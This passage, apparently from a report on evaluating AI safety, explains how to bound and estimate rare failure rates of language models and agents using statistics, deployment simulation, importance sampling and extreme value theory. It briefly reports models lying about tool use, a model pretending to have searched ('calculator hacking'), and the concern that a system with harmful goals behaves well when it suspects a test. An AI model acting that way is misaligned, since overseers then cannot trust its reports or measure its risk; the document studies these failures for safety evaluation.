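If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

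(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. At other confidence levels, the 3 becomes ln(1/α), where α is the accepted chance of error, so the bound at 99% confidence is about 4.6/n.

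| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in ten million | 0.1 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers use to test language models. The last row is the number of clean tests the company would need to show that the agent wipes the whole database no more than once in ten million tasks, which is equal to 30 years of the agent's work. The gap between testing and use is wider for a popular chatbot. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with the billions of queries a model may process each day. After 10,000 clean tests, a chatbot that handles a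 billion queries a day could still fail 300,000 times a day.

A 95% bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound. Papers also use different confidence levels. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models on school mathematics problems, reports an upper bound of 5.3 in a million for a million trials with no failures. That figure is the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval. The 95% bound in the table would be 3 in a million.

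A test with no failures always gives a lower limit of zero for the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a serious limitation of the Clopper-Pearson method, since getting a nonzero lower limit requires an enormous number of samples when the true rate is small. A test with no failures can't distinguish an agent that will never delete a record from one that does so once in a million tasks.

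An agent is also likely to pass such a test only if its true failure rate is well below the target. If the target is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that, the agent has a 22% chance of completing three million tests without a failure. If the true rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. After one failure, the 95% bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 4.7 million tests in all. It would probably fix the fault instead, but then it would have a different agent to test. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that another long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident in it.

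### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the failure rate is low, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before the tests. The test results then shift weight toward the rates that make those results more likely.

In Kaur's example, someone thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to only 44%. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers it to 7%. Clean tests that are strong evidence against common failures are therefore almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur finds that even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds of the higher rate if it is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of it.

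The data contain so little information that the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The table shows what four analysts would conclude if the agent completed 10,000 tests without a failure.

| Belief before the tests | Expected failures in a year | Chance of a year without failures |
|---|---|---|
| All rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 100 | 1% |
| Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 | 50 | 10% |
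| 50% that failure is impossible, 50% that the rate is 1 in 100,000 | 4.8 | 52% |
| 50% that failure is impossible, 50% that all rates are equally likely | 0.01 | 99.99% |

The first two priors are standard ways to express ignorance, but their values in the last column differ by a factor of ten. The first gives almost the same 95% upper bound as the rule of three, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1.9/n.

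The last two analysts both start with a 50% chance that the failure is impossible. The fourth becomes almost certain of it because their prior spreads the other 50% evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1, so only one ten-thousandth of that half falls on rates below 1 in 10,000. Tests with no failures quickly rule out nearly all the higher rates, leaving little besides "impossible". The even spread amounts to a strong belief that if the agent can fail at all, it fails often, even though it looks open-minded.

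According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate, and then sees the program run for some time without failing, should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. So to give it a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

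A confident prior reduces the amount of failure-free testing needed, but only because most of the conclusion is already in the prior. In another example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of surviving another million. One prior that permits this conclusion gave the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before any testing, so the tests raised the figure by only four percentage points.

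### The limit in safety engineering

Safety engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini cite the best-known target, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. They don't find it excessive, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft carries many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

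*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing would take for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The average time to a first failure would be over a million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing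 it improves reliability less.

Other kinds of evidence were not enough either. A development method's good record is weak evidence after only a few projects. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after n successes in n projects, an observer who began with no view should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten. They concluded that nobody could validate such high reliability in complex software before using it for a very long time. One alternative was to design the surrounding system so that safety did not depend on the software being that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for instance, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

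Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

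Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take far longer, because relative precision depends on how many failures the tester has seen, and 20% requires about 96. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to tell whether the cars cause fewer injuries.

Prior knowledge can raise or lower the 275 million miles. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) require only one prior belief, the probability that the cars already meet an engineering goal of being 100 times as safe as human drivers. They assume the least favorable prior that fits this belief. This prior places all the remaining probability just above the fatality rate that the tester wants to rule out, where reducing it takes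 the most miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

For the agent, with a claim of at most one failure in a million tasks and a goal of one in 100 million, the same calculation gives about 750,000 tests without a failure for the confident assessor and 5.2 million for the doubtful one. The smaller number is justified only if the confidence has a basis, such as a permission check that an engineer has verified. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less test driving.

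The old results only partly apply to language models. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but take little time to test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrinks to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls don't work that way. The company's agent is closer to the exception, because the company can run thousands of copies at once. At an assumed 10 cents per test, three million tests would cost $300,000. The 30 million tests needed for the database wipe would cost $3 million, six times the expected yearly loss from wipes in the earlier example, so the company may find better uses for the money.

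In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. They also denied having set any fixed numerical limit for all software. But they wrote that once enough tests can be run, confidence depends on whether the testing setup and the judgment of the outputs can be trusted.

### Tests that resemble one another

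Testers often write a small number of templates and fill in different names, dates and amounts. Suppose the company's 10,000 test emails come from 100 templates with 100 variants each. If the agent handles one variant of a template correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so the 10,000 emails provide less evidence than 10,000 unrelated emails would.

A correlation ρ measures how strongly variants of one template share their outcomes. At 0 they are no more alike than any other two emails, and at 1 they all pass or all fail together. For a group of m variants, the variance of the number of failures is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tests. Dividing the number of tests by this factor gives the effective sample size:

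10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10,000 / 10.9 ≈ 900.

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 emails provide about as much information as 900 independent tests. Putting 900 into the rule of three raises the upper bound from 300 failures a year to about 3,300. This is a rough figure, because the formula that gives 900 describes the spread of an estimated rate rather than the chance of seeing no failures. Under the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe failure rates that vary between groups, 10,000 emails with no failures would be equivalent to about 2,300 independent tests, and the upper bound would be 1,300 failures a year.

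Adding more variants of each template helps little. By the formula for the effective sample size, a template at ρ = 0.1 counts as at most 1/ρ = 10 independent tests, so 100 templates count as at most 1,000, however many variants each has. The beta-binomial model puts no such cap on the value of a result with no failures, but ten times as many variants would still not quite double that value. If the company instead wrote 1,000 templates with ten variants each, the same total of 10,000 emails would count as about 5,300 independent tests under the formula.

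Nobody can measure ρ from a test without failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) study a related case in which one failure changes the chance that the next run fails. They treat that dependence as unknown and ask how confident the assessor is that it exists. Similarly, the company could report its bound for several values of ρ.

### Mistakes by the judge

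A judge can flag a good output or miss a bad one. Suppose the agent gives dangerous advice in 1 of 100,000 replies, and the judge, a language model that checks the replies, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good ones. A million replies would include about 10 dangerous ones. Even if the judge catches all 10, it also flags about 1,000 good replies, so under 1% of its flags are correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate about 100 times too high.

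The company could subtract the expected number of false flags, but only if it knows the false-flag rate very precisely. If it measures that rate on 10,000 replies known to be good, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, which is 32 times the failure rate it is trying to find. It would be better to have people read all 1,010 flagged replies, provided they make far fewer mistakes than the first judge.

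Missed failures are harder to handle because the judge flags nothing for testers to reread. If the judge catches only half of all failures, a clean result from n tests gives an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate instead of 3/n. Measuring the share it misses requires known failures. When real ones are rare, testers usually have to make them up, and the made-up failures may be easier to spot. The company avoids most of this problem where a program can check the outcome directly, as with deleted records.

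### Deployment simulation at OpenAI

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to estimate a model's failure rates before release, using a method called deployment simulation. The researchers draw a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply from each, and have the new model write another. An automated audit searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. Another language model then counts the known kinds, using fixed instructions. After release, the researchers repeat the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

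The team tested this on four models in the GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use or producing disallowed sexual content. The forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, were only partly made in advance, because the team improved its method after the release. It filed new forecasts on April 20, 2026, one day before any of its members looked at the outcomes.

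The simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

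But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation came closer for 8 of those. Its advantage is therefore in predicting rates that change, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

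The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences, every forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the real rate.

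An agent that uses tools is harder to simulate, because letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses. A model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The company could test its agent similarly, using a copy of the customer database from the date of each email.

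OpenAI writes that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, though some rates below that would still matter to the company. The rule of three gives a similar limit, about 1 in 230,000, for the roughly 700,000 conversations in the GPT-5.4 sample.

The threshold is higher, about 1 in 35,000, for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any new kind that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations. A kind with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. They allow for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. The agent could have an unknown fault just below this threshold and fail more than 28 times a year.

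Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, which is a form of importance sampling.

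## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary testing

Plain random sampling quickly becomes expensive as failures get rarer, because its precision depends on how many failures the company has seen. A relative error of 10%, meaning a standard error equal to a tenth of the failure rate, requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the company would need a million samples to see that many. At 1 in 10 million, the rate assumed for database wipes, it would need a billion samples, which would cost $100 million at 10 cents each.

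Most methods for rarer failures make the failure common during the test, then correct the estimate to account for this. They can change which emails arrive or how the agent answers, because chance affects both. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities, so it can answer the same email differently each time. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that a model's sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. The agent's failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all the emails that customers send. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every email carries this risk, or that one email in 10,000 always causes a failure and the others never do.

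### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means sampling from an altered source in which the rare event is common, then reweighting the samples to estimate its true probability. Suppose the company wants to know how often the agent wrongly deletes a record in response to a particular email.

1. The company makes an altered version of the model that deletes records more often.
2. The altered model answers the email k times.
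3. A judge marks each answer x with h(x) = 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it isn't.
4. For each failure, the company computes p(x), the probability that the original model would write exactly this answer, and q(x), the same probability for the altered model. Each is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
5. The failure gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by k.

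If the original model deletes the record once in 10,000 answers and the altered model does so in half of its answers, and the deletion answers have the same wording in the same proportions for both models, every deletion has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A hundred answers from the altered model contain about 50 deletions, whose weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives an estimated deletion rate of about 0.0001 for the original model. The relative error is about 10%, and it would take a million answers to get the same error with plain sampling.

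The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. The altered model writes a failed answer x with probability q(x), and each such answer counts with weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x. The expected contribution of x is therefore q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x), and summing p(x) over all possible failures gives the original model's failure probability. This works as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

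An unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time. Suppose the original model sometimes mistakes the record for a duplicate and sometimes misreads a complaint as a request for deletion, each once in 20,000 answers. The altered model makes the duplicate mistake in half its answers but misreads the complaint only once in a million. The weights are then 0.0001 for the duplicate mistake and 50 for the misread complaint. If each test uses 1,000 answers, no misread complaint appears in 999 out of 1,000 tests, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining test one appears, and the estimate is about 5%, or 500 times too high. The average across all the tests is correct, but a company that runs one test will probably get the low figure, with a standard error too small to reveal the problem.

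The variance of the estimate is the sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all failures, minus the square of the true probability, all divided by k. It becomes very large when some failure is much less likely under the altered model than under the original. In this example, a relative error of 10% would take 25 million answers, 25 times as many as plain sampling. Long answers increase the variance further because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives a weight of about 17,000.

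One safeguard is to draw a share λ of the answers from the original model and the rest from the altered one, and compute the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the test never needs more than 1/λ times as many samples as plain sampling. If a tenth of the answers come from the original, the 25 million in the example falls to about 4 million. The ideal altered model would write only failures, in the same proportions as the original. All weights would then be equal and one answer would be enough, but building this model would require knowing the failures and their probabilities in advance.

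### Harmful answers from open models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 313 harmful queries from a public test set. The queries were worded plainly, without tricks to get around a refusal. For each query, each model first gave one "greedy" answer, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

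| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing one answer per query therefore reveals little about what happens when many people ask the same thing. However, the right-hand column is sensitive to judge errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the queries through those errors alone.

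To estimate the probability for each query with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in choosing a token, so that it refused less often. To limit the difference between the altered model and the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities and let the original take over after the first few tokens. From then on the ratio of probabilities is exactly 1, so only the opening of the answer affects the weight. They used a tenth of the queries to choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switch point.

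With 1,000 samples per query, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to harmless queries, and it helped most where these failures were rarest.

The comparison with plain sampling is weak for the smallest probabilities. If harmful answers occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 plain samples contain one on average and none 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which plain sampling found nothing, so the comparison can't show whether their estimates for those queries are too high. They report one estimate of 5 in a trillion, which is far smaller than any they could check.

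They then had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the models' safeguards. The rewordings changed the estimated probabilities by orders of magnitude. For a query about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. When this model answered each of 100 queries 100 times, the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the worst ones.

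Most users will not use the worst of 25 rewordings, but it can still determine the overall failure rate. If people used the original xenophobia query and its rewordings equally often, the rewording that fails 28% of the time would by itself put the average above 1%. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model fails when people ask in their own words.

The method has two drawbacks for the company. It requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model usually doesn't have. The weight also has to cover everything the agent writes over the many steps of a task. Replies from the database cancel out of the ratio because they don't depend on which model sent the command, but the weights can vary much more over thousands of tokens than over one short answer. Angell and colleagues propose an extension to long conversations but tested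 only single answers from models that don't reason at length first.

### Interpolating between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they replace the weights with a trend line. A model scores every candidate token before choosing one. They mix the two versions' scores in varying proportions, measure how often each mixture gives harmful answers, and extend the trend to the original model. In their experiments, the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share of the mixture grew. For example, if the rate were 10% at a 60% share and 1% at a 70% share, the line would predict 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

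One test of the method used a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and harmful requests for which the model had given no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method had to pick out the requests that would produce at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling. But the test measures only how well a method sorts requests, and the sorting could be perfect even if every estimate were ten times too low.

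The straight line was observed in one pair of models, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere. If the rate in the example fell by a factor of 100, rather than ten, over the last tenth of the way, the true rate would be one in a million. More samples would not remove this error, whereas an importance sampling estimate converges on the true rate as samples are added.

### Subset simulation

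Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If every event in a series F₁, F₂, …, F includes the next, then

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ given F₁) · … · P(F given the event before it).

Suppose the company wants to know the chance that a random email leads the agent to change more than 1,000 records. It runs the agent on 1,000 emails and finds that the top 100 each led to more than 3 changed records. It then makes a small alteration to each of those 100 emails and runs the agent again. If an altered email still leads to more than 3 changed records, the company keeps it and alters it again. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. Nine steps from each of the 100 emails give 900 more, making a new set of 1,000 that all lead to more than 3 changed records. The rule for proposing alterations has to preserve the emails' relative frequencies, so that the set resembles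 a random sample of all emails above the threshold.

The company repeats this with the top tenth of the new set, which might exceed 20 changes, and then with the top tenth of the set after that, which might exceed 150. If 20% of the last set leads to more than 1,000 changes, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000.

This takes 3,700 runs. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 18%, and plain sampling would need about 160,000 runs to match it. The real error is larger because altered emails resemble the ones they came from. Still, each time the failure becomes ten times rarer, this method needs only 900 more runs, while plain sampling needs ten times as many as before.

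The method requires a measure of severity that guides the search toward the failure. If mass changes come from a different fault than changes to 20 or 150 records, selecting emails that cause the smaller changes may lead the search away from those that cause mass changes.

### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies subset simulation to language models with a method called RareTrap. The method only requires sending prompts and reading responses, so it also works on commercial models. Text has no natural "small alteration", so RareTrap starts from a random list of 200 numbers, which a fixed formula turns into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt. The prompts are random strings of tokens, not requests that a user would write.

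They looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. Both waste computing power, though neither is dangerous in itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" reasoning setting, a tenth of the first set of prompts led to more than 878 tokens, a tenth of the second set to more than 1,719, and a tenth of the third set to more than 8,118. About a third of the fourth and last set reached 20,000. Multiplying the four fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.034%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. With the same surrogate, the estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open models, the behavior was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate its probability.

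The two commercial models reached these rates in different ways. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. For Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so the estimate applies to the model and filter together.

Eshra and colleagues warn that these figures are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use. The choice of surrogate alone can change them by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary and to 0.93% of those built from another model's. Using one surrogate for every model allows them to be compared on the same prompts, but they may rank differently on prompts that people write.

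The researchers checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four settings, with five runs each, and the average estimate fell within the plain-sampling interval in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range these checks cover. Their lowest estimate for any model is about 2 in 10,000, which plain sampling can still measure, so they have not yet demonstrated the method on the much rarer events where it would save the most. The method can also stall when successive thresholds tie. In one variation with Qwen3-14B, two successive thresholds were both 275 tokens, and the researchers reported no probability for that run.

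### Searching among answers without an altered model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, keep the prompt fixed and search among the answers. They give each answer x a score φ(x) and aim to sample answers in proportion to

e^(−λφ(x)) · p(x),

where p(x) is the model's own probability and λ sets how strongly the sampling favors extreme scores. To do this, they cut an answer at a random point, have the original model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version according to its score. Because they know exactly how the formula favors each score, they can reverse its effect and combine samples from several values of λ to recover the original probabilities.

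Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. Many of the extreme answers were highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which counts as difficult under a readability formula based partly on word length. In the far tail, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly their full size, so the researchers trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

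The method needs a score that changes gradually as the agent gets closer to the failure. The agent either deletes a record or doesn't, so the company would need a substitute score, such as the highest probability the model gave to a delete command at any step.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also samples only from the original model. As the model writes many answers in parallel, the method periodically shifts sampling toward the partial answers that seem most likely to end in the failure. In methods of this kind, when a partial answer is continued in two copies, each copy gets half its weight, which keeps the estimate correct on average. How much the method reduces sampling depends on recognizing early which answers are likely to fail, which may be hard if the agent's decision to delete comes without warning.

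### Learning which questions cause failures

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses importance sampling to choose test questions. The questions are mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, and at first every value is equally likely to fill a blank. After each of ten rounds, the values that appeared in failed problems become more likely to be chosen, and the final estimate uses weights to correct for this.

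This works because the failures cluster on particular inputs. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for errors in a majority vote among 16 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template. With votes among four answers on the same template, the saving was only 6%. Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the mistakes that a model makes consistently on particular inputs. The company's agent acts on a single answer, so its failures would probably cluster less. Most savings across the experiments exceeded a factor of two, but many were below five, and there was practically no saving where the errors were spread widely.

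The search also can't start without failures, because a round that produces none leaves the probabilities of the values unchanged. The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few errors. The error rates they estimated were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, higher than the 1 in 100,000 meant by "five nines" in the title.

### Estimating without an example of the failure

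The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* set out an earlier and more ambitious program to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. There are too many possible inputs to search, and an AI system with harmful goals might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Such a system would occasionally misjudge whether it was being tested. Its chance of causing a catastrophe on a given input might be tiny, but it would still be far higher than a harmless system's, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

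The proposed method models how activations vary inside the network and calculates how often they would combine to produce the failure. If the failure requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not measure a probability this small. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the features are independent. If they were always active together, the true probability would be 1%.

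Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on very small language models with one, two or four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when a random input made a particular token the model's top choice. They measured how often this happened using about 4.3 billion random inputs, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model to estimate those probabilities.

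Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the token more likely. The other two extrapolated from activations on ordinary inputs. One of these split each internal state into two parts that were uncorrelated across the sample, then paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

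*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the parts in the pairing can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, which biases the estimate. Suppose the failure occurs only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in 1 in 1,000 inputs. Assuming independence would give an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000, but if the extremes always coincide, the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

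Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling probably returns zero when the search finds no failing input. A company would most want another method in that case, but that method's estimate would also be hardest to check then.

### Comparing the methods

The table gives the lowest failure rate at which each method was compared with plain sampling. At the lowest rates, these comparisons are based on only a few failures, or even one.

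| Method | Access needed | What is random | Rarest rate checked | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues: altered model | Model's internals | Answer | 1 in 10,000 | Altered model almost never makes some of the original's mistakes |
| Pernice and Aranguri: interpolation | Token scores of two models | Answer | 1 in 100,000 | Trend bends before it reaches the original |
| Dorman and colleagues: sampling by score | Ability to restart an answer partway | Answer | About 1 in 4 million | No score changes gradually toward the failure |
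| Eshra and colleagues: subset simulation | Prompts and responses | Query; also the answer for commercial models | No lower than 2 in 10,000 | Failure is not an extreme form of something milder |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*: learned questions | Prompts and responses | Query and answer | About 1 in 10,000 | Failures are spread out, or none appear at the start |
| Wu and Hilton: importance sampling | Model's internals | Query | 1 in a billion | Search finds no failing query |
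| Wu and Hilton: extrapolation | Model's internals | Query | 1 in a billion | Parts treated as independent vary together |

The two lowest rates in the table come from toy models. None of these studies tested an agent that uses tools, so the company would have to validate any method on its own system, starting with a failure common enough to count directly.

Methods that vary only the answer also leave out the emails that the company did not test. Suppose one email in 100,000 makes the agent delete a record 10% of the time, and no other email ever does. The agent would then wrongly delete one record a year. If the company tested 1,000 random emails, there would be a 99% chance that the sample included none of the dangerous ones. Even a perfect method would then find an elicitation probability of zero for all 1,000. To estimate the risk from the untested emails, the company has to extrapolate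 from the tested emails to worse ones, and extreme value theory addresses this kind of problem.

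## Forecasting the worst cases in use from the worst cases in tests

A test can provide evidence about dangerous emails even if it includes none, because some of the tested emails come closer to causing a failure than others. To use that evidence, the company needs a rule for how much worse the worst email gets as the number of emails grows. Extreme value theory provides such a rule. It is the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them.

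### The largest of many draws

Suppose someone draws n independent values from the same distribution. The largest stays at or below x only if all n do, so

P(largest ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))^n ≈ e^(−n·S(x)),

where S(x) is again the probability that one value exceeds x. For large n, only the far tail of the distribution affects the result.

The largest value usually keeps growing with n, so statisticians shift and rescale it to see whether its distribution settles into a fixed shape. *How long should a block be?* (2026) states the central theorem: if the distribution settles without collapsing onto a single value, it must have the form

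exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)),

where z is the rescaled maximum and ξ describes the tail. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−z)). The sign of ξ separates three limiting forms. In the table, the "typical largest" of n draws is the value that one draw in n exceeds.

| Limiting form | Example | Typical largest of 1,000 draws | Of 10,000 | Of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (ξ = 0) | Exponential, mean 1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
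| Fréchet (ξ = 1/α, above 0) | Pareto, smallest value 1, α = 2 | 32 | 100 | 316 |
| Reversed Weibull (ξ below 0) | Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |

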